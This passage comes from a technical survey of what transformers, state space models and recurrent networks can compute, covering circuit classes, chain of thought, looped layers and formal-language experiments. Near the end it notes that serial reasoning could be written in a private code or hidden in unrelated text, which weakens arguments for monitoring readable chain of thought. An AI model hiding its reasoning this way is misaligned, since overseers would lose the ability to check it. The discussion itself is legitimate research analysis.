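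Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also found the S5 word problem in chess. They place a black rook and four black queens side by side, and show how twelve legal moves can swap two of these pieces while White moves a piece back and forth. If the notation gives only the starting and ending square of each move, finding the rook's final square requires composing the swaps. Standard notation also names the moving piece, which may make the task easier.

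### Three groups of sixty elements

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested their prediction on the word problems of three groups, each with 60 elements so that the networks had the same number of symbols to learn. The first group, A5, consists of the shuffles of five cups that can be made with an even number of swaps, and its word problem is NC1-complete. The second is addition modulo 60, where order does not matter. The third, A4 × Z5, combines the even shuffles of four cups with addition modulo 5. Order matters in this group, but it is solvable, so its word problem is in TC0.

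After each symbol, the network had to output the product of all the symbols so far. The researchers trained on longer and longer sequences and recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. One layer was enough for an ordinary recurrent network on all three groups, whatever the length. It was also enough for IDS4, a variant of S4 that computes a full matrix from each token. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, for both A5 and A4 × Z5. Transformers needed at least as many as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

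The theory predicts the result for A5, but the TC0 bound cannot explain the result for A4 × Z5. Either these networks cannot express a solution with a fixed number of layers, or they can but do not learn it in training. Later work on diagonal matrices partly answers which is the case.

### Where state space models and transformers differ

S4, Mamba and transformers are all in TC0, but they do not recognise the same languages. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) studied models with diagonal matrices and finite precision, which they defined as a fixed number of bits after the binary point and integers of any size. They proved that if the gates depend on the token and are never negative, as in Mamba, the regular languages these models recognise are exactly the star-free ones.

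Take the language of strings with no two b's in a row, which C-RASP cannot express. Write b as 1 and a as 0, and let the first layer compute

hₜ = ¼ hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

The first layer's state is at least 1.25 after bb and always below 1.09 after ab, so a threshold of 1.2 separates the two cases. The second layer stores a 0 until that state exceeds the threshold, and then stores a 1. It uses a gate of 0 to erase the old value and a gate of 1 to keep it. The whole computation needs only a few bits, however long the string is.

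The general proof uses Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that any automaton can be broken into a chain of simple components. Each component reads the input and the states of the components before it. For a star-free language, the components can all be memory cells like the one in the second layer, and an SSM can simulate each of them.

These models cannot recognise PARITY because their output approaches a fixed value on a long run of 1s, while the correct answer keeps alternating. Each 1 multiplies the state by the same gate a and adds the same number b. With a = ½ and b = 1, for example, a state that starts at 0 goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. With a gate of 1 or more, the state can grow without limit, but the layer's normalisation still makes the output approach a fixed value. S4, which applies the same matrix to every token, cannot recognise PARITY either, at least under a mild condition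 on the matrix's entries.

A model with non-negative gates can still count by setting a gate to 1, and Sarrof and colleagues use such counters to recognise Dyck-1 and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The model can also count the 1s in a string, but the usual output layers cannot determine whether an arbitrarily large count is odd.

Recurrence also has a disadvantage that circuit classes do not capture. A recurrent network with log precision cannot recognise the copy language ww, although ww is in AC0, because its state is too small to store the first half of the string. A transformer can look back at the first half. Sarrof and colleagues cite experiments by Jelassi and colleagues in which transformers copied strings better than SSMs did.

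To test their theory, Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on 27 languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 100. It learned all eleven star-free languages, including at the longer lengths, but did poorly on all seven other regular languages. On the nine counter languages, it was accurate at the training lengths but did worse than transformers on longer strings. A possible explanation is that the theory's solutions for star-free languages keep the state small, while its counters grow with the input. LSTMs learned all 27 languages.

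### Gates that change sign

A state space model can recognise PARITY with a single number as its state if the gate that multiplies the state can be negative. The state starts at 1, each 1 in the input multiplies it by −1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. On the input 1011, the state becomes −1, −1, 1 and then −1. The final value is negative, so the number of 1s is odd.

Mamba cannot do this because it computes its gates with an exponential function, which keeps them between 0 and 1. In 2025 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues replaced each gate a with 2a − 1, which extends the range to between −1 and 1. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) credits them with a proof that an SSM with finite precision can solve PARITY only if at least one layer has a negative eigenvalue. In a diagonal SSM, the eigenvalues are the gates. Counting modulo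 3 and similar tasks need complex eigenvalues, which can rotate the state by a third of a turn.

Shakerinava and colleagues determined exactly which groups a model with complex, token-dependent gates can track at finite precision. One layer can track a group only if the order of its operations does not affect the result. Each token multiplies a coordinate of the state by a gate λ and adds a number b. If λ shrinks the coordinate, repeating the token erases what was stored there. Repeating any shuffle often enough also restores the original order, so the network must give the same answer as it did before the repetitions. Its answer therefore cannot depend on the erased coordinate. If the coordinate instead grows or drifts without limit, finite precision cannot represent it.

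That leaves rotations around some centre. Suppose one token rotates the state by half a turn around 0, which takes h to −h, and another does the same around 1, which takes h to 2 − h. Applying the first and then the second takes h to h + 2, so repeating the pair moves the state further away each time. All the rotations of a coordinate must therefore share a centre. Such rotations give the same result in any order, so the same must be true of the group's elements.

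With more layers, a model can handle some groups in which order matters. Two layers can track the shuffles of three cups by following the stages of the TC0 circuit. The first layer tracks the parity of the flips, and the second adds up the signed rotations.

In general, k layers are enough if and only if the group G has a chain of subgroups

G = Gₖ ⊵ Gₖ₋₁ ⊵ ⋯ ⊵ G₀ = {e}

that ends with the identity e, in which each subgroup is normal in the one before it, and order stops mattering in each Gᵢ₊₁ once differences within Gᵢ are ignored. Each layer handles one step of the chain. The shuffles of three cups need two layers and those of four cups need three. The shuffles of five cups have no such chain, so no number of layers is enough. Unlike the result from 2024, this does not depend on TC0 ≠ NC1.

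The group A4 × Z5 has a chain of length two, so a two-layer model with complex gates can track it. Mamba cannot track it at finite precision, because its non-negative gates prevent it from tracking any group with more than one element. The same theorem rules out addition modulo 60, for which the number of layers Mamba needed did not grow steadily with sequence length. The two results are compatible because the 2024 experiment tested each network at a length it had trained on, while the theorem concerns whether a model can track inputs of all lengths.

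Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested whether they reached at least 90% accuracy at length 100 or more. Mamba failed on every group. AUSSM, which has complex gates, learned all six groups in which order does not matter with only one layer. With two layers, it failed on the shuffles of three cups and the even shuffles of four, although it can express solutions to both. It did learn the three-cup solution when training started close to a hand-built version, and the result worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training, so the earlier failure on three cups was a problem with training.

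### Matrices that mix coordinates

Diagonal matrices change each coordinate separately. To track the cups directly, a model must be able to move information from one coordinate to another. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, uses the matrix

Aₜ = I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ

where the vector kₜ and the number βₜ depend on the token. If kₜ has length 1, the matrix multiplies the part of the state that points along kₜ by 1 − βₜ and leaves the rest unchanged. With βₜ = 2, it reflects the state, an operation known as a Householder reflection.

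Suppose the state has five coordinates, with a 1 at the position of the cup being followed and 0s elsewhere. If β = 2 and k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, the matrix swaps the first two coordinates, which represents swapping the first two cups. Other choices of k give the other swaps. Any shuffle of five cups can be written as a sequence of at most four swaps, so a single DeltaNet layer can solve an NC1-complete problem if the input gives each shuffle as such a sequence.

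The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative, and at finite precision it cannot even recognise PARITY. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range to 2, which allows negative eigenvalues. In 2025, Julien Siems and colleagues proposed DeltaProduct, which applies several of these steps for each token. Four steps are enough for any shuffle of five cups, but each extra step adds computation.

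Other models mix coordinates differently. RWKV-7 replaces the identity matrix in DeltaNet's formula with a general diagonal matrix, and replaces kₜkₜᵀ with an outer product of two different vectors. Permutation-diagonal models use Aₜ = PₜDₜ, where Dₜ is diagonal and Pₜ has a single 1 in each column and 0s elsewhere. Pₜ can represent an automaton's transitions for one input symbol, so a model of this kind can simulate any finite automaton, using one coordinate per state.

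### From TC0 to P

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare these designs with nonlinear recurrent networks. They also use the class PNC1, which lies between NC1 and L. PNC1 contains the languages that circuits of logarithmic depth can recognise by adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers and then checking whether the result is positive.

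Every linear recurrent network is in PNC1, because a PNC1 circuit can multiply the network's matrices in a tree. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve a PNC1-complete problem with four layers. They multiply n arbitrary 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and check the sign of an entry of the product. The first three layers rewrite blocks of these matrices as products of the restricted matrices that the design allows, and the last layer carries out the multiplication. Permutation-diagonal (PD) models stay in NC1, because the product of two PD matrices is also a PD matrix. A circuit only has to compose the functions that the P matrices represent and multiply the matching diagonal entries.

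Nonlinear networks can solve problems that are probably harder to parallelise. In one such problem, the input lists one-way roads between numbered towns, sorted by starting town, with at most one road leaving each town. The question is whether a traveller starting in town 1 reaches town 6. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that this problem is L-complete. If the roads are 1→3, 2→5, 3→4 and 4→6, the network stores the traveller's current town, changes it to 3, skips the road from 2, and then changes it to 4 and 6. This needs only log precision, but the network has to compare each road's starting point with the stored town. A linear update could make these moves if it had a separate coordinate for every town, but the number of coordinates is fixed however many towns there are.

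With polynomially many bits, one number can store a whole stack. If the number is s, the network pushes a bit v by computing v + s/2. Starting from 1, pushing a 1 gives 1.5, and then pushing a 0 gives 0.75. The top bit is 1 when the number is at least 1, and the network can remove it by reversing the calculation. Two stacks can represent the two sides of a Turing machine's tape, so these networks can solve P-complete problems.

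The table gives the depth of the circuits with two-input gates that simulate each type of network. The term log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach a very small number.

| Network | Class | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | TC0 | log n |
| Permutation-diagonal | NC1 | log n |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | log n · log* n |
| Nonlinear, log precision | L | log² n |
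| Nonlinear, polynomial precision | P | No fixed power of log n, unless every problem in P is highly parallel |

For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is between 16 and 20, and log² n is between 256 and 400. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues estimate the overhead of DeltaNet and RWKV-7 at these lengths as a factor of 3. For nonlinear networks with log precision, the factor is 16 to 20. No one has proved that this overhead is necessary, but avoiding it would require faster parallel algorithms for L-complete problems than any now known.

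The steps above NC1 also depend on numbers that grow with the input. Multiplying n of these 3 × 3 matrices can produce entries as large as 3ⁿ⁻¹, which take about 1.6n bits. A recurrent network whose state has a fixed number of bits is a finite automaton, whether its updates are linear or not, so it can recognise only regular languages, all of which are in NC1. Nonlinear updates may still make a task easier for such a network to learn.

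Merrill, Jiang and colleagues trained several networks on problems of size 1 to 100 and tested them up to size 300. On the road problem, all did well at the training sizes, but only the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect on larger problems. On matrix multiplication, the nonlinear network, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did well at the training sizes and mostly kept their accuracy on longer inputs, while transformers and Mamba did much worse. These results match the ranking, but the bounds are asymptotic, so the experiments also reflect differences in what the networks learn.

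### Recurrent layers in large language models

Developers have trained both RWKV-7 and models with DeltaNet-type layers at large scale. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues mention Kimi Linear and note that hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention, are now widely used. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists production models from NVIDIA and IBM among those that use variants of Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forget gate to DeltaNet. A common design has one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones.

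A hybrid of attention and Mamba layers is still in TC0, because both kinds of layer are. Gated DeltaNet is less clear-cut. Mishra and colleagues group it with diagonal models that cannot leave TC0, but DeltaNet's matrix is not diagonal. They also describe its eigenvalues as typically positive, which rules out PARITY at finite precision. What a production model can track therefore depends on the range of β as well as the type of layer.

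M²RNN returns to nonlinear updates. Mishra and colleagues argue that older recurrent networks were poor language models mainly because their states were too small. Their design stores a matrix Hₜ instead of a vector:

Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ),  Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

The matrix W is the same for every token, kₜ and vₜ contain the new information, and the gate fₜ determines how much of the old state remains. In models with 410 million parameters, this design increased the state from 1,360 numbers to 86,016. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 33.45 to 22.97 on the Wikitext data. Adding only the forget gate reduced it to 26.95, and enlarging only the state reduced it to 26.41.

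The next table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. All of them trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Retrieval is the average accuracy on six tasks that require finding information in a text.

| Model | Wikitext perplexity (lower is better) | Retrieval, % |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 41.8 |
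| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 42.2 |
| GRU, an older nonlinear network | 14.80 | 25.2 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 37.9 |
| Mamba-2 with attention | 13.10 | 55.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 13.51 | 51.4 |
| M²RNN with attention | 13.00 | 55.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention and five M²RNN layers | 12.85 | 55.1 |

These results do not follow the order of the complexity classes. Among the models without attention, Mamba-2 had the lowest perplexity, although it is in TC0, and the GRU was worse than every linear model. M²RNN's state was a third the size of Gated DeltaNet's, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Adding attention helped much more than changing the type of recurrence, especially for retrieval.

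Mishra and colleagues attribute the gains of their hybrids to nonlinear state tracking, with attention handling retrieval. This explanation is plausible for Gated DeltaNet, where five M²RNN layers also raised the average score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, from 23.1 to 31.2. But the hybrid with Mamba-2 was only 0.1 perplexity points behind the one with M²RNN, and none of these language benchmarks isolates state tracking.

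The direct test of M²RNN's state tracking used shuffles of three cups. After training at length 128, M²RNN and the GRU were at least 99.5% accurate up to length 512. DeltaProduct with two steps per token was almost perfect up to length 256 and then declined, and Gated DeltaNet failed to learn the task, even with negative eigenvalues. The results show an advantage in learning, but not that M²RNN uses any power beyond TC0, because TC0 circuits can also track three cups.

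The main drawback of M²RNN is slower training, because the tanh means the steps must be computed one after another. Some researchers avoid this by guessing all the states at once and repeatedly correcting them with a linear approximation, which takes about log² n time for sufficiently predictable networks. Mishra and colleagues think this method needs too much memory for large models, so they use nonlinear layers sparingly instead. Replacing a single layer of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid with M²RNN lowered its perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and slowed training by at most 6%.

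## What changes when a model can write out steps or repeat its layers?

The TC0 bound applies to a transformer that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers and then answers. A model that first writes intermediate tokens and reads them back, called chain of thought, makes a new pass for every token. With enough tokens, it can solve every problem in P. A model that repeats its layers more often on longer inputs can also solve problems outside TC0, if TC0 ≠ NC1. It probably cannot solve every problem in P, but it keeps most of the transformer's parallelism.

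### Why written steps add power

Within one pass, information only moves up through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many operations can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. When the model writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer in the next pass. The next pass can therefore start from a result that took the previous pass all of its layers to compute.

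In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this to simulate any Boolean circuit, with the model writing one token for each gate. The position vector at each step contains the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feedforward network applies the gate, and the model writes a 0 or a 1. For example, the model writes 29 tokens for the five-bit majority circuit with 29 two-input gates, and the last token is the answer. The construction works for circuits of any depth and needs only constant precision.

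With polynomially many steps, these transformers recognise exactly the languages that have polynomial-size circuits. This class, P/poly, is larger than P and contains undecidable languages, because the position vectors do not have to be uniform.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose shuffles of five objects. One group of networks gave only the answer, and another wrote out the partial results first. A third group had to predict the partial results during training but could not read them back, which separates the effect of the written steps from the effect of extra training information. Only the networks that wrote out steps solved the task well. The others mostly scored around 20%, the same as guessing one number out of five.

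### How many steps does it take?

A model that writes only a logarithmic number of steps can still be simulated in TC0. Suppose a model reads a thousand symbols and then writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can have a separate part for each one. Each part checks, for all ten tokens at once, whether the model would write that token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The number of chains is still polynomial in n when the model writes c log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but it is exponential when the model writes n tokens, and the circuit would then be too large.

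Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that about n steps are enough for every regular language. For the S5 word problem, the model writes the arrangement of the cups after each shuffle. At each step, the previous arrangement is the token it has just written, and attention retrieves the next shuffle from the input. The feedforward network can then look up the new arrangement in a table with 120 × 120 entries.

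The difficult part is retrieving the right shuffle. To write the fortieth arrangement, the model has to attend to the fortieth input symbol. It can count the tokens it has written, but a count x at position i appears as the average x/i, so the same count looks different at different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. The network forms the vector

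(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

and layer normalisation scales it to length 1. The pair (x/i, 1/i) points in the same direction as (x, 1), so the scaled vector no longer depends on i. The dot product of the hashes of two numbers q and k is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which is 1 if q = k and less than 1 otherwise. For 3 and 4 it is about 0.997. For 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the construction relies on average-hard attention, which picks out the highest score however small the lead.

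### Simulating a Turing machine

The same technique lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The model cannot change a token after writing it, so it does not keep an up-to-date copy of the tape. It finds the symbol the machine reads next by reconstructing one cell of the tape from the recorded steps.

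1. **Recover the head position.** One attention head averages all the moves so far, with +1 for right and −1 for left. The result is the head's position divided by the number of tokens, and the hash removes the denominator.
2. **Find the last write there.** Another head attends to earlier tokens with the same head position. A second term in the score, too small to outweigh a match, favours later tokens.
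3. **Read the symbol.** The head copies the symbol that the machine wrote in that step. If no earlier token matches, the cell is blank.

The feedforward network then looks up what the machine does in its current state with that symbol, and the model writes the next token. Here is a record of five steps, starting on cell 0:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
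| 2 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | left |

The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is on cell 1 at step 6. It wrote to that cell in steps 2 and 4, and it reads the 1 from step 4 because that write was later. The input is on a separate read-only tape, which the model reads by attending to the input token at the head's position.

This construction adapts one by Pérez and colleagues for transformers with a separate encoder. Many later proofs reuse their techniques, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Besides average-hard attention, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a position cannot attend to itself and that layer normalisation can act on selected parts of a vector.

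A transformer with polynomially many steps can therefore solve every problem in P. It cannot solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time. The transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so reading n input tokens and writing t more takes about (n + t)² operations on short numbers.

With a linear number of steps, the transformer recognises only context-sensitive languages, because a linearly bounded machine can simulate it. The machine has enough memory to store all the written tokens, and computing each new one takes only logarithmic extra memory. It is less clear whether linearly many steps are enough for every context-free language. If they were, there would be a parser for these languages that runs in roughly quadratic time, and none was known when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote.

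### Softmax attention and counter machines

Real transformers use softmax, which cannot easily single out a position whose score is only slightly higher than the others. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by simulating a counter machine instead, which has a fixed set of states and a few whole-number counters. At each step, the machine tests which counters are zero, adds a fixed amount to each counter and changes state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can.

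In the simulation, each written token records the transition that the machine just made. To find a counter's current value, the model counts how often each transition has occurred, multiplies each count by the amount that transition adds to the counter, and sums the results. C-RASP can do this without locating any particular step, so a softmax transformer can too.

For example, a counter machine can test whether the number of 1s is even by repeatedly subtracting 2. With four 1s, the counter reaches 0 after two steps and the model accepts. With five, the counter goes to 3, 1 and then −1, where no transition applies, so the model rejects. C-RASP cannot recognise this language, called PARITY, without written steps.

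Counting alone loses the order of the symbols. C-RASP with chain of thought can recognise every recursively enumerable language in which the order is irrelevant or fixed in advance, as in aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but it cannot recognise the mirror-image strings, however many steps it takes. This is because Jiang and colleagues prove that, for strings up to any length n, an automaton with polynomially many states can accept the same strings as such a program, while the mirror-image strings, like the copy language, need exponentially many states.

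Relative position encodings, which add a fixed bonus to the attention score for certain pairs of positions, remove this restriction. The construction also multiplies the attention scores by log n, so that attention can stay focused on a few positions in long inputs. The model first writes filler tokens until the total length, written in binary, encodes where one of the letters occurs in the input. It repeats this for each letter and then runs a counter machine on the resulting numbers. This method needs more than two million tokens for an input of only 20 symbols. The theorem therefore establishes what softmax transformers can compute, but not how many steps they need, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work.

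Their experiments used simulated counter machines for five arithmetic problems, such as recognising prime numbers. The networks trained on inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, accuracy was at least 99.7% for unary numbers and 100% for binary numbers with relative position encodings. Without these encodings, binary accuracy was between 64% and 95% at the training lengths and 0% at 201 to 300 symbols.

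### How few steps are enough?

For transformers with hard attention, some of these chains are provably close to the shortest possible. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that PARITY needs a number of written tokens proportional to n.

The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing some input symbols so that each vector depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols. The model computes each written token with a fixed number of attention lookups, so fixing a bounded number of further symbols determines that token. If the number of tokens grows more slowly than the input length n, most of the input is still free after every token, including the answer, has been fixed. Flipping one free bit then changes the parity but not the answer, so the model gets some inputs wrong.

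The same method shows that regular languages in AC0 need no written steps, while all other regular languages need a number proportional to n. Addition is also in AC0 and needs no steps, but multiplying two n-digit binary numbers needs at least linearly many because of the digits in the middle of the product. The school method of multiplication takes about n² steps, but Amiri and colleagues found a chain of about n log n tokens based on the Fourier transform.

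Blank tokens are a poor replacement for written ones in a hard-attention transformer. With only blank tokens, it needs more than polynomially many to compute PARITY. Transformers with average-hard attention can count, so polynomially many are enough for them.

These bounds do not depend on a conjecture, but they cover only the worst case and only hard attention. They cannot hold for every kind of transformer, because Chiang and Cholak's softmax network recognises PARITY without writing out any steps, although it is hard to find by training. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model could both express and learn a much shorter chain. In their experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers still learned the task when the chain kept only every k-th parity, up to about k = 3.

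### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer repeats a block of layers, and the number of repetitions can grow with the input. Each repetition uses the same weights, so a deeper computation needs no new parameters. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, proves that about log n layers are enough to recognize every regular language. The network can combine shuffles in a tree, as the NC1 circuit does, with a fixed number of layers for each level. The tree for a million shuffles has about twenty levels, while the chain of thought for the same problem has about a million tokens. In the paper's experiments, the depth at which training succeeded closely matched what the theory requires.

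At least if TC0 ≠ NC1, a model can compute more by repeating its layers a logarithmic number of times than by writing a logarithmic number of tokens. This is because each repetition updates the vectors at all n positions, while each token adds only one symbol.

A looped transformer that also has blank padding tokens can determine whether one-way roads lead from one town to another. It gets a blank token for every group of three towns. In each round, it records a path from town a to town c if it already has a path from a to some town b and one from b to c. Each round doubles the maximum length of the paths found, so the number of rounds needed is logarithmic in the number of towns.

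This problem lets us determine exactly what looped transformers can do. Let TCᵈ be the class of languages that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth O((log n)ᵈ) can recognise. In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, for every d ≥ 1, transformers with polynomially many padding tokens and O((log n)ᵈ) repetitions recognise exactly the languages in L-uniform TCᵈ.

One direction is simple. Each repetition is a TC0 computation, so a circuit can stack O((log n)ᵈ) of them. The other direction has three steps:

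1. A machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations. It accepts if a path leads from its starting configuration to an accepting one. A padded transformer that can solve the road problem can therefore solve every problem in L.
2. By the definition of L-uniformity, a machine with logarithmic memory can generate the circuit for each input length. The transformer can therefore generate it too, and store its description in the padding tokens.
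3. The transformer evaluates the circuit, using a fixed number of layers for each level of gates.

The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding and repetition as complementary because padding provides workspace and repetition provides sequential depth. Together, the classes TCᵈ for all d make up NC, the problems that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in a number of steps polynomial in log n. If NC ≠ P, models with chain of thought can solve some problems in P that models with padding and repetition cannot, such as deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string.

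### Context-free languages in logarithmic depth

With padding and about log n repetitions of its layers, a transformer can recognise the language of any fixed context-free grammar, including Greibach's hardest context-free language. This is because every context-free language is in LOGCFL, whose circuits have logarithmic depth, so LOGCFL is contained in TC1.

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) examines how much looping and padding a transformer needs to recognize context-free languages. A standard parser such as CKY works through longer and longer stretches of the string, so its sequential running time is exponentially longer than the transformer's. In exchange, the transformer needs a very large number of padding tokens. It needs fewer if the grammar is unambiguous, meaning that no string has more than one parse tree. Recognizing the set of true Boolean formulas requires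 no padding, only a logarithmic number of repetitions. In experiments, looping and padding modestly improved results on some of the context-free languages tested, so the practical value of these constructions is still uncertain.

### Are language models limited to TC0?

The TC0 limit applies to a transformer that answers immediately or writes a number of tokens that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. It also applies to each step in a longer chain, but not to the chain as a whole. The common claim that language models are limited to TC0 is therefore false for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

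| Addition to a fixed-depth transformer | Languages it can recognise |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or about log n written tokens | Only languages in TC0 |
| About n written tokens | Every regular language; none that is not context-sensitive |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P |
| Any number of written tokens | Every recursively enumerable language |
| About log n repetitions | Every regular language |
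| Padding and about log n repetitions | Exactly TC1, which includes every context-free language |
| Padding and about (log n)ᵈ repetitions | Exactly TCᵈ |

The exact results assume average-hard attention and log precision. The number of steps also matters for diffusion language models, which fill in tokens in any order, often several at a time. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *LED* that these models stay in TC0 with logarithmically many steps if they never change a token after filling it in. If they can revise tokens polynomially many times, they can solve every problem in NC1.

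Some arguments that a model must do hard serial reasoning in human-readable text also rely on the TC0 bound, which gives them limited support. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the S5 word problem at every length unless it writes more than logarithmically many tokens, and polynomially many blank tokens do not change this. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that following a chain of links to its end also takes more than a constant number of written steps. But these results are asymptotic, so they do not give the length at which a particular model has to start writing. Since about log n layers are enough to track shuffles, a few more layers can double the length that a model handles without writing. The tokens also don't have to be readable, since the Turing machine simulation works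 equally well if the model writes its record in a private code or hides it in text about something else. The argument does not apply to looped models, which can do serial work without writing it down. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of iterations.

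## Which ranking better predicts what trained networks learn?

The Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy predicts fairly well which languages recurrent networks learn, but neither it nor circuit complexity does so for transformers. Transformers learn Dyck-1, which is context-free, and fail on PARITY, which is regular, although both languages are in TC0 and outside AC0. C-RASP, the small programming language for counting, predicts which languages transformers learn much better than either ranking.

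Most of the experiments measure length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on strings longer than any in the training data. Success on short strings alone is weak evidence, because a network can fit them with a rule that fails on longer ones.

### Counting languages and regular languages

In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained small transformers and LSTMs on 27 languages. Nine, including Dyck-1, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and k-Shuffle Dyck, require counting, and the other 18 are regular. The networks received only strings in the language and predicted, after each symbol, which symbols could come next. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right, so guessing would score close to zero.

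Transformers without position vectors did well on the counting languages. On strings two to three times as long as the longest in training, they scored 100% on Dyck-1 and aⁿbⁿcⁿ and 93% on 2-Shuffle Dyck. In the network trained on 2-Shuffle Dyck, the attention output had a correlation of 0.99 with the current depth divided by the number of symbols so far, which suggests that the network had learned to count.

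The regular languages were harder for transformers. On PARITY, they scored 68.7% at the training lengths and 0% on longer strings. On (aa)*, which contains only strings made of an even number of a's, they scored 100% and 0% respectively. LSTMs scored 100% on all 18 regular languages, including on the longer strings.

One failure seems to have come from the experimental set-up. Dyck-1 with brackets nested at most two deep is regular and in AC0, yet transformers scored only 3.1% on longer strings. To detect when the depth limit is reached, the network has to count a run of opening brackets. It cannot do this without position vectors or a start marker, because attention then averages identical vectors and gives the same result however long the run is. Position vectors make counting possible, but longer strings contain positions that never occurred in training. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024),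 in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, retested the regular languages with a start marker and randomly shifted positions, so that training covered every position vector. Transformers then generalised to longer strings on the bounded-depth languages but still failed on PARITY.

### Fifteen tasks in Chomsky's order

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. Each task required the network to produce an output, such as the input in reverse order, and the task's level in the hierarchy depends on the kind of automaton that can produce that output. The models included transformers, LSTMs, simple recurrent networks (RNNs), and RNNs with an added stack or tape.

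The table shows how many tasks each architecture solved. A task counts as solved if the best run got at least 90% of the output symbols right on the longer inputs.

| Network | Regular (4 tasks) | Context-free (4) | Context-sensitive (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| RNN with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| RNN with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

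The hierarchy predicts well what the first three networks learn, and their memory resembles that of the matching automata. They seem to have learned the expected methods. On arithmetic with brackets, for example, the stack network stored its current result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed. The tape network's failures included binary multiplication, for which it would need more steps than it can take.

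The LSTM's one success above the regular level was Bucket Sort, the task of sorting numbers from a small fixed range. It is context-sensitive but only requires counting how often each number occurs.

The Chomsky hierarchy does not predict which tasks transformers learn. They solved Bucket Sort and one regular task, Even Pairs, which only requires comparing the first symbol with the last. Their best score on PARITY was 52%, about the same as guessing. Delétang and colleagues tried five ways of encoding position and suspect that all of them produce unfamiliar vectors on longer inputs.

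Circuit complexity does not explain the transformer's results either. An AC0 circuit can compute each output symbol for at least six of the tasks, including reversing a string, duplicating it and adding two binary numbers, but the transformer solved only one of them, Even Pairs. Bucket Sort is outside AC0, because sorting a string of 0s and 1s puts the more common symbol in the middle, so a sorting circuit also computes MAJORITY. Circuit classes also do not explain the results of the simple RNN, which solved PARITY but could not reverse a string.

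### Why the training signal matters

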